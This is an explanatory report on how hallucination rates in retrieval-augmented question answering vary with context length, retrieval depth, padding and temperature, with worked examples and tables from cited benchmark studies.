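# Hallucination Rates and Context Length in Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering

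## What hallucination rate, context length and temperature mean

In retrieval-augmented question answering, a language model answers a question from documents that a person or a search program has placed in its prompt. Companies use it to query contracts, manuals and personnel files that the model never saw in training. Sometimes the model states as fact an answer that the documents do not support, which in this setting is called a hallucination.

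Suppose a property firm keeps leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. It puts 10 of these documents in a prompt and asks for the monthly rent on one lease and the pet deposit on another, which has no pet clause. It then asks the same kind of question with 100 documents in the prompt, and again with 600. The share of hallucinated answers might rise at each step, or fall at first and rise later. Roig (2026) built almost exactly this test in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*. His benchmark, RIKER, generates these three kinds of document from a database of invented facts, so the right answer to every question is known in advance. His prompts held 110, 369 and 637 documents.

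### Tokens, windows and passages

Language models process text as word pieces called tokens. Usually a short common word is one token and a long or rare word is several. Context length is the number of tokens of supplied text in the prompt. Roig's three document sets contained about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, with roughly 300 tokens per document. At that rate, the firm's three prompts hold about 3,000, 30,000 and 180,000 tokens.

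Context length differs from the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens a model accepts. Many models now have advertised windows of more than a million tokens, as Roig (2026) notes in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, a larger study with the same benchmark. A 30,000-token prompt has the same context length whether the window is 128,000 tokens or a million.

Some collections are too large for any window, and filling even a large window takes a lot of computation. A retrieval system therefore searches the collection and fetches only the passages that look relevant to the question. Passages can be short. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens. The number of passages fetched for a question is the retrieval depth, often written *k*. Some of the fetched passages will be distractors, which resemble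 the evidence but do not answer the question.

### Three outcomes, many rates

A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain, which means it declines to answer or responds that the documents do not contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sort responses into these three groups and report each as a share of all questions.

Wrong answers come in two kinds. A grounding error occurs when the documents contain the answer but the model misses or misreads it, for example by giving the wrong rent when the lease states the right one. A fabrication occurs when the documents don't contain the answer and the model makes one up, such as a pet deposit when the lease has no pet clause. Testers count fabrications using absent-answer probes, which are questions whose answers they have deliberately left out of the documents. The model should abstain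 on these probes, but abstaining on the rent question is a failure because the lease contains the answer.

A few responses fit the scheme badly. *Sufficient Context* reports that leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient, partly from memory and partly by guessing, which is right half the time on a yes-or-no question. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested 400 questions per dataset with the supporting passages removed and labelled any answer that was still correct a "gold leak". A gold leak is a hallucination by the strict definition, because nothing in the documents supports it, but it counts as correct against an answer key. The strict definition compares answers with the supplied evidence, while an answer key compares them with the world, a distinction that *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026)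 traces through the field's competing definitions. Roig mostly avoids the problem by inventing the people and companies, so the model has nothing to remember about them. Responses with coherence loss, in which the output loops until it hits the length limit, also fit badly because they may never reach an answer.

"The hallucination rate" is ambiguous even when each outcome is clearly classified. Suppose the firm asks 100 questions at one context length, 90 with answers in the documents and 10 probes with answers that are absent from them. On the 90, the model gives 68 correct answers, makes 10 grounding errors and abstains 12 times. On the 10 probes, it abstains 8 times and fabricates an answer twice. In total, it answers 80 questions and abstains on 20.

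| What counts as a hallucination | Share of all 100 questions | Share of the 80 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding errors and fabrications (12) | 12% | 15% |
| Fabrications only (2) | 2% | 2.5% |

Published work uses these versions and others. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, gives one formula that divides wrong answers by all questions, W/N, and another that divides them by answered questions, W/(C + W), where C is the number of correct answers. *KGHaluBench* (2026) excludes abstentions from the denominator of one of its two rates. The numerator also varies. *CiteGuard-RAG* (2026) reports a broad rate that includes incorrect answers and a narrow one that counts only claims that the retrieved and cited evidence does not support.

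Three more denominators give much higher figures for the firm's 100 questions. Roig divides fabrications by the number of probes, which gives 2 out of 10, or 20%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions, which gives 12 out of 32, or 37.5%. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) takes the share of incorrect responses that were not refusals. Its denominator includes the 12 wrong answers and only the 12 needless abstentions, so the rate is 12 out of 24, or 50%.

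A reported hallucination rate means little without its formula. In the test by Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. That rate applies only to the 61% of questions the model did not answer correctly, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions. The test also supplies no documents, so its figures measure recall from training and are not comparable with rates from document question answering.

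Calculating a hallucination rate over all questions or only answered ones can change the slope of its curve as well as its height. Şenol tested a prompting method that lets models decline to answer, using eleven models and 817 multiple-choice questions. Wrong answers fell by about a third as a share of all questions, from 13.1% to 8.9%, but by about a fifth as a share of answered questions, from 13.1% to 10.3%, because the models now abstained on 12.3% of questions. If a longer context also changes how often a model abstains, the choice of denominator will affect how the hallucination rate changes with length. There is reason to expect such a change, since Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Separate counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each length would let readers compute whichever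 rate they need. Those counts would still depend on the scorer. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two automatic judges labelled 65.2% and 97.7% of the same answers hallucinatory.

### Temperature

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score *z* for every candidate token and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature, *T*, enters at the conversion:

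pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here pᵢ is the probability of candidate i, and the sum runs over all candidates. Dividing by a small *T* widens the gaps between scores, so the highest-scoring token gets more of the probability. At *T* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the highest-scoring token.

Suppose the firm asks what month a tenant gave notice, and there are only three candidate tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

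| Next token | Score | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "May" | 2 | 100% | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| "June" | 1 | 0% | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| "unknown" | 0 | 0% | 1.6% | 9.0% |

The formula does not refer to the documents. Temperature 0 is the best setting if the tenant did give notice in May, but if the file contains no notice, it produces the same fabrication every time, while temperature 1 produces an abstention in about one try out of eleven. A real model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step of the answer, so temperature's effect on a whole response is hard to predict from one step.

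Some models no longer let users set the temperature. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends keeping the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation says custom temperature values have no effect, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change for that model. Experiments on temperature therefore need models that still accept the setting. Roig's larger study ran 35 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.

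### The shape of a curve with three points

In this report, a hallucination rate is monotonic if it never falls as the context grows, and U-shaped if it falls and then rises. (Accuracy for the same data would form an inverted U.) Most experiments measure only a few context lengths, and at least three are needed to show a U. For rates r₁, r₂ and r₃ at three increasing lengths, monotonic means r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ r₃, and U-shaped means r₂ is lower than both r₁ and r₃.

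Roig's larger study has examples of each at 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. The figures here are the lowest fabrication rates at any temperature for each model and context length. Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B rose monotonically from 7.04% to 7.99% to 10.25%, while GLM 4.7 followed a U shape, from 16.27% to 10.42% to 46.73%. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 39.98% to 32.15%, but it ran only at the two shorter lengths, so we can't tell whether its rate would have risen at longer ones.

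With only three points measured, the minimum of GLM 4.7's curve could be anywhere between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. A curve with its minimum at 10,000 tokens would look monotonic in this test, because even the shortest prompt is longer than that. The firm's 10-document prompt, at about 3,000 tokens, is well below the tested range.

A small dip may also be noise. Qwen3 30B-A3B went from 36.11% to 35.07% to 41.04%, which meets the definition of a U by about one percentage point. Roig also ran a related model, Qwen3 235B-A22B, at a single length and temperature 0 on two servers with the same type of chip. The fabrication rates were 24.01% and 21.63%, a gap more than twice the size of the dip.

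### A different U: where the fact sits

The best-known U-shaped curve in research on long contexts plots accuracy against the position of the answer in the prompt. Liu and colleagues gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 documents, exactly one of which contained the answer, and moved that document from the start of the prompt to the end. Accuracy was high when the document came first or last and low when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy dropped by more than 20 percentage points, and in the worst positions among 20 or 30 documents it was below the 56.1% the model scored with no documents at all. Each curve holds the number of documents constant, so it shows the effect of position rather than context length. Plotted as error rates, the same data form an inverted U.

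"Lost in the middle" is therefore not evidence that hallucination first falls and then rises with length. Tests can still confuse the effects of position and length, because adding documents after the evidence lengthens the context and also moves the evidence toward the front. The position effect also changes with length. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that the loss in the middle is strongest while the input fills up to half of the model's window and declines sharply beyond that, leaving an advantage for text near the end. The effect varies by model, too. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that large models usually favor the end of the prompt over the start, with the reverse in at least one case. It is less clear how much this matters outside the laboratory, since *Layer-wise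 Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work in which the bias became marginal in practical retrieval settings. A careful test of length keeps the evidence at the same relative position or averages over many positions.

### Three ways to lengthen the context

Experiments on length follow three designs, and they measure different things.

**Retrieving more passages.** Testers raise the retrieval depth *k*, which keeps the question and the document collection constant but can change the evidence in the prompt. Liu and colleagues note that with a real search system, none of the top *k* documents may contain the answer, or many may. A deeper search can bring in the missing passage along with more distractors, which is one reason a curve of hallucination rate against *k* might bend. The wrong answers mix grounding errors with fabrications, and separating them requires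 checking whether the evidence was retrieved for each question.

In one test design, testers lengthen the context with irrelevant text while keeping the question, evidence and correct answer fixed. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) defines this design formally. The test starts with a short context of N₀ tokens and appends N − N₀ irrelevant tokens. If A(N) is the accuracy at length N, the accuracy lost to padding is P(N) = A(N₀) − A(N). Since the answer is always present, wrong answers are grounding errors. But P(N) also rises when the model abstains needlessly, so it cannot be read directly as a hallucination rate.

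**A larger document set with absent-answer probes.** Testers enlarge the set of documents and ask about facts that none of them contains. The correct response at every length is to abstain, so any specific answer is a fabrication. RIKER works this way, and *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) also puts absent-fact questions to models at several context lengths. The questions can change between lengths. In Roig's first study, the full list grew from 110 questions at the shortest length to 525 at the longest, and about a tenth of them were probes.

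If the same lease stays in the prompt while the number of other documents grows from 10 to 600, the firm's rent question is a padding test and its pet-deposit question is an absent-answer probe. If a search program chooses the documents instead, the rent question tests retrieval depth, and the lease may be missing from the prompt.

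## Experiments that retrieve more passages

When a search program chooses what the property firm's model reads, fetching more passages makes it more likely that the right lease is included. It also gives the model more of the other leases, each with its own rent.

### How two rising rates can make a U

Let R be the chance that the search finds the evidence. Let h₁ be the hallucination rate when the evidence is in the prompt, and h₀ the rate when it is missing. The overall rate is

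H = R × h₁ + (1 − R) × h₀

R cannot fall as more passages are retrieved, provided the longer list includes the shorter one. The other two rates can rise or fall, though distractors tend to raise h₁. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Passages fetched | R | h₁ | h₀ | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 2% | 30% | 13.2% |
| 20 | 0.80 | 3% | 30% | 8.4% |
| 50 | 0.90 | 5% | 32% | 7.7% |
| 200 | 0.92 | 12% | 40% | 14.2% |

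H falls from 13.2% to 7.7% and then rises to 14.2%, even though neither h₁ nor h₀ ever falls. Retrieving 50 passages instead of 5 finds the evidence for another 30% of the questions, and the hallucination rate on those questions drops from about 30% to 5% or less. Retrieving 200 instead of 50 finds the evidence for only 2% more, while h₁ more than doubles.

Deeper search lowers the overall rate when the questions it rescues outweigh the harm it does to the rest. In symbols, H falls from one depth to the next if

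ΔR × (h₀ − h₁) > R′ × Δh₁ + (1 − R′) × Δh₀

Here Δ is the change over the step, h₀ and h₁ are the rates before the step, and R′ is the chance, after the step, of finding the evidence. In the invented example, the left side is 5.6 percentage points and the right side is 0.8 at the first step, 2.7 and 2.0 at the second, and 0.5 and 7.1 at the third. The curve is a U if the left side is larger at first and the right side is larger later. R cannot exceed 1, so the left side must eventually shrink toward zero, and the curve then turns upward if h₁ or h₀ is still rising.

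The condition also depends on the gap between h₀ and h₁. A more cautious model with the same R and h₁ might nearly always abstain when the lease is missing, giving h₀ values of 2%, 2%, 3% and 5%. Its overall hallucination rate would rise from 2.0% to 2.8%, 4.8% and 11.4%. If both models answer correctly exactly when the evidence is present and they do not hallucinate, they have the same accuracy, at 58.8%, 77.6%, 85.5% and 81.0%. Accuracy that rises and then falls can therefore accompany either a hallucination rate that falls and then rises or one that rises throughout. Distinguishing these cases requires a count of abstentions, which most studies of retrieval depth do not publish.

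h₁ can also rise because harder questions join the group, rather than because of distractors. Questions whose evidence appears only at depth 50 are probably harder than those whose evidence ranks first. Tests that hold the evidence fixed avoid this problem.

### Accuracy over retrieval depth

In *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Leng, Havens and colleagues at the data company Databricks tested 20 models with between 2,000 and 125,000 tokens of retrieved text. The text was split into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens. The shortest prompts held one chunk and the longest about 250. The questions came from three sets: 139 on Databricks products, 150 on company financial reports (FinanceBench) and 534 from Natural Questions, a standard benchmark based on Wikipedia. A language model judged whether each answer matched the answer key. The table shows the share of correct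 answers for six of the models.

| Model | 2,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 125,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 58.2% | 74.7% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 83.1% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 46.7% | 67.1% | 75.2% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 76.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 43.2% | 58.7% | 66.8% | 63.1% | 52.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4 (0125 preview) | 46.6% | 61.4% | 66.4% | 62.2% | 58.5% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.5% | 59.1% | 62.3% | 59.4% | 58.7% | 42.6% |
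| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8% | 54.7% | 52.3% | 48.5% | 38.3% | 15.0% |

All 20 models improved as the context grew from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, but their results diverged at longer lengths. Seven lost at least ten points between their best length and the longest one tested, while GPT-4o stayed nearly level from 64,000 tokens on. Leng and colleagues describe the best commercial models as improving steadily, but o1-preview lost almost seven points after 64,000 tokens. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the lengths at which they peaked are out of date, but the pattern of a quick gain followed by a plateau or a fall has held up better.

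The same study measured recall, the share of questions for which the search finds the evidence, which is an estimate of R. On FinanceBench, recall was 9.7% with one chunk and was still rising at 64,000 tokens, where it reached 85.6%. On Natural Questions, recall was already 99.2% with five chunks and reached 100% with 13, at about 8,000 tokens. Beyond that length, there was no missing evidence left to retrieve for Natural Questions, so any errors occurred with the evidence already in the prompt.

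Natural Questions is also where Leng and colleagues looked at how models failed. They had GPT-4o sort failures into categories, and the mix differed greatly between models:

- GPT-4 mostly gave wrong answers. It named Ariana Grande and John Legend as the singers of a song by Lana Del Rey.
- Claude 3 Sonnet mostly refused, especially in longer contexts, because it treated the request as a copyright problem.
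- Gemini 1.5 Pro's safety filter blocked more prompts as they grew longer. Wrong answers were its next most common failure. (The accuracy scores leave out the blocked prompts.)
- Mixtral 8x7B repeated a word or produced irrelevant text.
- DBRX, Databricks' own model, often summarized the passages instead of answering once the context passed 16,000 tokens.

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet have similar accuracy curves, but hallucinations made up most of GPT-4's failures on these questions and only a minority of Claude's. The refusal category includes copyright refusals as well as replies that the documents do not contain the answer. Two of the three prompts also told the model to answer from its own knowledge if no passage was relevant. The study measured accuracy against an answer key, so its error rates cannot be read as hallucination rates.

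Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) later found a much flatter inverted U in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the top 50, 100 or 200 Wikipedia pages for each question and counted the answers that exactly matched the key.

| Dataset | 50 pages | 100 pages | 200 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.9% | 57.2% | 56.9% |
| TriviaQA | 82.9% | 83.9% | 83.1% |
| HotpotQA | 50.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% |

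The drop after 100 pages is less than one point on every dataset. All three curves bend the same way, which is some evidence that the drop is real, but the paper gives no margins of error and a single model produced all the curves.

Recall on Natural Questions rose from 75.8% to 82.0% to 87.0% over the same depths, but the model made less use of the evidence. For every 100 questions whose evidence the search had found, correct answers fell from about 74 to 65. This ratio is rough. On TriviaQA, the model answered 82.9% of questions correctly with 50 pages, although the search had found a listed evidence page for only 66%. The remaining correct answers must have come from other pages or from the model's memory, so recall computed from a list of approved pages can understate R considerably.

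### Better search brings harder distractors

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, found that accuracy tended to decline sooner with a better search program. They compared BM25, which ranks passages by shared keywords, with e5, which ranks them by similarity of meaning. With 40 passages from each, e5 found the evidence for 90% of Natural Questions items and BM25 for 73%. When they gave four models more passages, accuracy with e5 rose and then either dropped sharply or leveled off, while accuracy with BM25 generally kept rising or slipped only a little.

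This is partly because, by 40 passages, there were few questions for which e5 had yet to find the answer, so retrieving more helped less. The passages it retrieved by mistake were also closer in meaning to the question, and so more likely to mislead. Jin and colleagues call such distractors "hard negatives". To test their effect separately, they put one passage containing the answer in each prompt and added a growing number of distractors. Accuracy generally declined in all three models tested. Distractors from e5 reduced accuracy more than those from BM25 or random passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did well with random passages but not with retrieved ones. This implies that a test padded with random text will underestimate the harm from retrieving many passages.

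Jin and colleagues moved the highest-ranked passages to the two ends of the prompt and left the weakest in the middle. This hardly changed accuracy for small sets of passages but consistently improved it for large ones. Since the passages were the same, part of the decline in accuracy as more passages are retrieved comes from where the evidence is placed rather than how much text surrounds it.

Passage size also affects answer quality. *LongRAG* (2024) compared short and long retrieval units within a budget of about 40,000 tokens. With short units, recall reached 91% at 200 units, but answer quality dropped significantly, which the paper attributes to hard distractors. With long units, recall and answer quality both improved or leveled off as the number of units rose from one to eight. Two hundred short passages from many pages probably contain more of these distractors than eight whole documents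 do, even at the same context length. Plotting answer quality against the number of passages can therefore produce a quite different curve from plotting it against tokens.

Distractors can come from the same document as the answer. Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, asked four models to find the hypothesis behind a stated finding in articles averaging about 18,000 tokens. Going from 5 to 10 to 20 paragraphs generally helped or made no difference, but the models often did worse with the full article than with selected paragraphs. They had trouble locating the statistical evidence however many paragraphs they were given. Even with exactly the right paragraph, they scored between 0.47 and 0.55 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

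These results all concern accuracy or F1. Testing whether distractors produce unsupported answers requires questions whose evidence is certain to be missing. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) has 300 such questions about the game *Minecraft*, along with 700 that the game's wiki does answer. The search covers the wiki as of March 2025, and the 300 questions concern features that the wiki documented later. One asks how many armor points copper horse armor gives. The retrieved passages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, which could prompt a model to guess.

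With five passages per question, 12 models correctly acknowledged that they lacked the answer to 59.4% of the unanswerable questions using BM25 search, 54.7% using a hybrid of keyword and semantic search, and 49.8% using a full system that added query rewording and reordering by relevance to the hybrid. Accuracy on the answerable questions was 70.1% with the hybrid and 71.4% with the full system. All 12 models abstained correctly less often with the full system than with the hybrid, but few of the differences for individual models were statistically significant. The effect is small and in the same direction as the one Jin and colleagues found, in which passages that match the question better make it harder for models to notice that the answer is absent.

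### What models do when the evidence is missing

Estimating h₀ and h₁ requires deciding which prompts contain enough evidence. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer. That answer need not match the answer key, which can be wrong or out of date. The context may spread the answer over several facts, as long as the model does not have to supply a missing fact that connects them. For example, a document that gives the birthplace of Bob's mother is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born.

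People labeled 115 examples by this rule, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with them on 93%. Checking whether the correct answer appears in the text agreed with them on 81%. In three question sets, the share of questions labeled as having sufficient context rose modestly when the text limit went from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, and hardly at all from 6,000 to 10,000.

For the 115 examples, the paper gives wrong answers and abstentions separately. The remaining answers in each group were correct.

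| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Abstained, sufficient | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |

The columns for wrong answers estimate h₁ and h₀. The gap between the two rates is 33 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and less than 3 for GPT-4o. If deeper search raised R from 0.6 to 0.9 without changing either rate, Claude's hallucination rate would fall by 10 points and GPT-4o's by 0.8. Even a slight increase in h₁ would cancel GPT-4o's gain, so its curve could rise from the start while Claude's formed a U. These estimates are rough because only 52 of the examples have insufficient context, so each one shifts that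 group's rate by about two points, and because the two groups contain different questions.

Joren and colleagues started their comparison at zero documents. They tested two small open models on 500 questions from each of two question sets that often require combining several facts.

| Model and dataset | Wrong, no documents | Wrong, with retrieval | Abstained, no documents | Abstained, with retrieval |
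|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 20.8% | 26.8% | 76.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 24.2% | 22.8% | 57.0% | 40.4% |
| Mistral 7B, MuSiQue | 63.6% | 59.4% | 29.8% | 11.8% |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 60.4% | 44.2% | 7.6% | 9.2% |

Retrieval raised the share of wrong answers only for Llama on MuSiQue. Without documents, Llama had abstained on three-quarters of the questions in that dataset. Retrieval also raised its share of correct answers from 2.8% to 19.6%. When a model abstains less, some of the new answers are right and some are wrong, so accuracy and hallucination can both rise.

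In the blog post *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), who coauthored the paper, report a more dramatic result: Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The two percentages do not cover the same questions. In the underlying paper, the no-context results cover a whole dataset, while the insufficient-context results cover only the questions whose retrieved text was insufficient, which may well be harder.

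This objection doesn't change the direction of the effect. Even if all of Gemma's wrong answers without documents were on questions that later had insufficient context, those questions make up 55.4% of MuSiQue, so Gemma could have got at most 10.2 / 0.554, or 18.4%, of them wrong. The limit is about the same for HotpotQA. It rises to 45.1% for FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, because only 22.6% of its questions are in that group. Whichever dataset the figures describe, insufficient text raised Gemma's rate by at least 21 percentage points on the same questions. A few unhelpful passages can therefore raise hallucination even when the context is short.

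In other studies, by contrast, models abstained more often with retrieval. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some both with and without extended reasoning. On average, the models said they did not know the answer to 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without retrieval and 56.4% with five passages. Of the 40 configurations, 38 improved significantly. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for research groups, reports that with the top five results in the prompt, Qwen3.6 abstained on 74.9% of questions, up from 22.6% without retrieval, and Qwen3.8 on 49.8%, up from 4.0%. When the search missed the relevant document, these models treated the information as unavailable and no longer tried to answer from memory, so they scored worse overall than without retrieval.

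Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in how the models behaved without documents. In the experiments by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it had no documents, so adding text could only make it answer more often. The models in *DeclineCraft* seldom said they did not know when they had no documents. They attempted an answer to about half of the unanswerable questions, and on about a third they asserted without support that the item or feature did not exist. That left far more room for passages to make them abstain more often. The prompt also matters, because it can tell a model to use only the documents or allow it to use what it remembers. The value of h₀ therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and going from no documents to a few can raise or lower the hallucination rate.

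### Splitting the text and asking in stages

If a long prompt hurts because it mixes the evidence with distractors, one remedy is to show the model less text at a time. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro one window of pages at a time, starting with the pages the search ranked highest. They stopped if the model found the answer and gave it the next window if it replied that the answer was not in the text.

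This method matched or slightly beat the best single prompt. It scored 57.8% on Natural Questions, 83.9% on TriviaQA and 52.0% on HotpotQA, compared with 57.2%, 83.9% and 51.8% for 100 pages at once. It used an average of 65 to 77 pages per question, which is 23–35% fewer than the 100-page prompt and more than 60% fewer than the 200-page prompt.

Staging replaces one long reading with a series of decisions about whether to abstain, and the model was bad at those. When shown only windows without a relevant page, it gave a false answer 54.3% of the time, even though the prompt specified what to write if the answer was missing. This result directly measures h₀ and is the only one in the study that counts hallucinations. Adding up to eight worked examples to the prompt, half of them showing a correct abstention, made no significant difference.

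The method works because good ranking keeps empty windows, those with no relevant page, rare. With windows of 60 pages, the best size on Natural Questions, the model read fewer than 0.5 empty windows on average before reaching one with a relevant page. Reversing the order raised this average to 3.8 and lowered accuracy considerably. If the model's errors were independent, it would get past one empty window 46% of the time and past two only 21% of the time. Smaller windows contain fewer distractors but require more abstentions in a row, so the best window size balances h₁ against h₀.

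### Counting wrong answers and abstentions at each depth

Some systems let the model decide how often to search. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested this with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because they concern the future, rest on a false premise or leave out something essential. As they raised the limit on o4-mini's searches from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions improved sharply with the first search, peaked at about seven and then leveled off. The share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined to answer fell throughout.

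Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The paper's headline figures, 24.0% and 12.8%, are the relative changes.) Abstention may have fallen partly because few documents mention that something is unknown. Only 13–22% of the documents the models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. When all the retrieved documents did, the models abstained on 89–99% of the questions, compared with 16–20% when all the documents seemed to support an answer. The questions in those two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a deeper search will mostly add documents that seem to offer an answer.

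In a search loop like this one, the model also writes new queries, so the number of searches does not measure depth alone. Thakur and colleagues varied only depth, giving eight models 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 passages from a single search. The first two columns of results average the eight models' scores. The last two combine them into a total failure rate for two mixtures of questions, counting every response that was neither a correct answer nor a correct abstention.

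| Passages | Correct abstention, unanswerable | Accuracy, answerable | Failures if 30% are unanswerable | Failures if 70% are unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.5% | 54.7% | 44.2% | 42.7% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 64.5% | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 68.2% | 35.8% | 41.2% |
| 5 | 52.4% | 70.4% | 35.0% | 42.2% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 72.2% | 34.5% | 43.4% |

As the number of passages increases, accuracy rises and correct abstention falls at every step. Unsupported responses to the unanswerable questions therefore also rise at every step, from 41.5% to 50.1%. These include replies that the item does not exist, which the models had no way of knowing. The trend in total failures across answerable and unanswerable questions depends on the proportion of each. When 30% are unanswerable, as in the benchmark, total failures keep falling up to ten passages, but when 70% are, they fall slightly up to three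 passages and then rise slightly.

The same models and the same search thus produce a falling, U-shaped or rising curve, depending on how many questions have answers in the documents. Retrieving more passages would help a company whose staff mostly ask about things its files cover, but it might hurt one whose staff often ask about missing clauses.

The totals are failure rates rather than hallucination rates, because they include needless abstentions and give half credit for partly correct answers. Individual changes between passage counts are also noisy. Seven of the eight models abstained correctly less often with ten passages than with one, but Qwen3 32B rose from 56.0% to 56.7%. Two runs of Qwen3.5 122B-A10B with five passages gave 41.7% and 36.0%, a larger difference than the average change from five passages to ten. In a separate comparison of 11 models, correct abstention also fell,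 from 56.8% with five passages to 51.7% with ten. All the prompts were short. Each passage had about 1,500 characters, so ten came to only a few thousand tokens, less than an eighth of the shortest context in Roig's tests.

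## Experiments that lengthen the context around fixed evidence

If the property firm's tester pads a prompt that always contains the right lease, the padding can change only h₁, the hallucination rate when the evidence is present. Any change must come from the amount of added text, its content, or how far it moves the evidence from the question. Testers separate these causes by varying the padding.

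### Padding with little or no content

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested two open models (Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They split each problem into evidence and a question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens between them. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams), HumanEval (short programming exercises) and VarSum, their own task, in which the model adds up three of 50 listed numbers.

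The padding was Paul Graham essays, blank spaces, or masked tokens, which occupy positions in the prompt but are hidden from the model. In another version, the spaces came before the evidence, so the evidence stayed next to the question. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the two open models lost at 30,000 tokens.

| Model and task | Accuracy, no padding | Essays | Spaces between | Spaces before | Masked |
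|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, VarSum | 96.0% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 68.0% | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6% | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1% | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
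| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

Both models lost accuracy on every task with every kind of padding. They lost 7 to 20 points even when the evidence came right before the question, though they always lost more when essays separated the two. Differences of a few points mean little, because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and Mistral's score on GSM8K without padding varied from 64.2% to 70.6% between experiments.

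The paper's headline range of losses, 13.9% to 85%, is also in percentage points. The low end matches Mistral's loss on MMLU with 7,500 tokens of essays, and the high end matches Llama's loss on VarSum with 30,000. Some losses are smaller, such as Llama's 5.4 points on GSM8K at 7,500 tokens.

To check that the models could still find the evidence, Du and colleagues asked them in a separate run to recite the problem word for word. Llama recited 97% of MMLU problems exactly, with or without 30,000 tokens of essays, yet adding the essays lowered its MMLU accuracy from 63.2% to 39.0%. But at the same length, Llama's exact recitations fell by 17 points on VarSum, and Mistral's fell by 28.9 points on MMLU.

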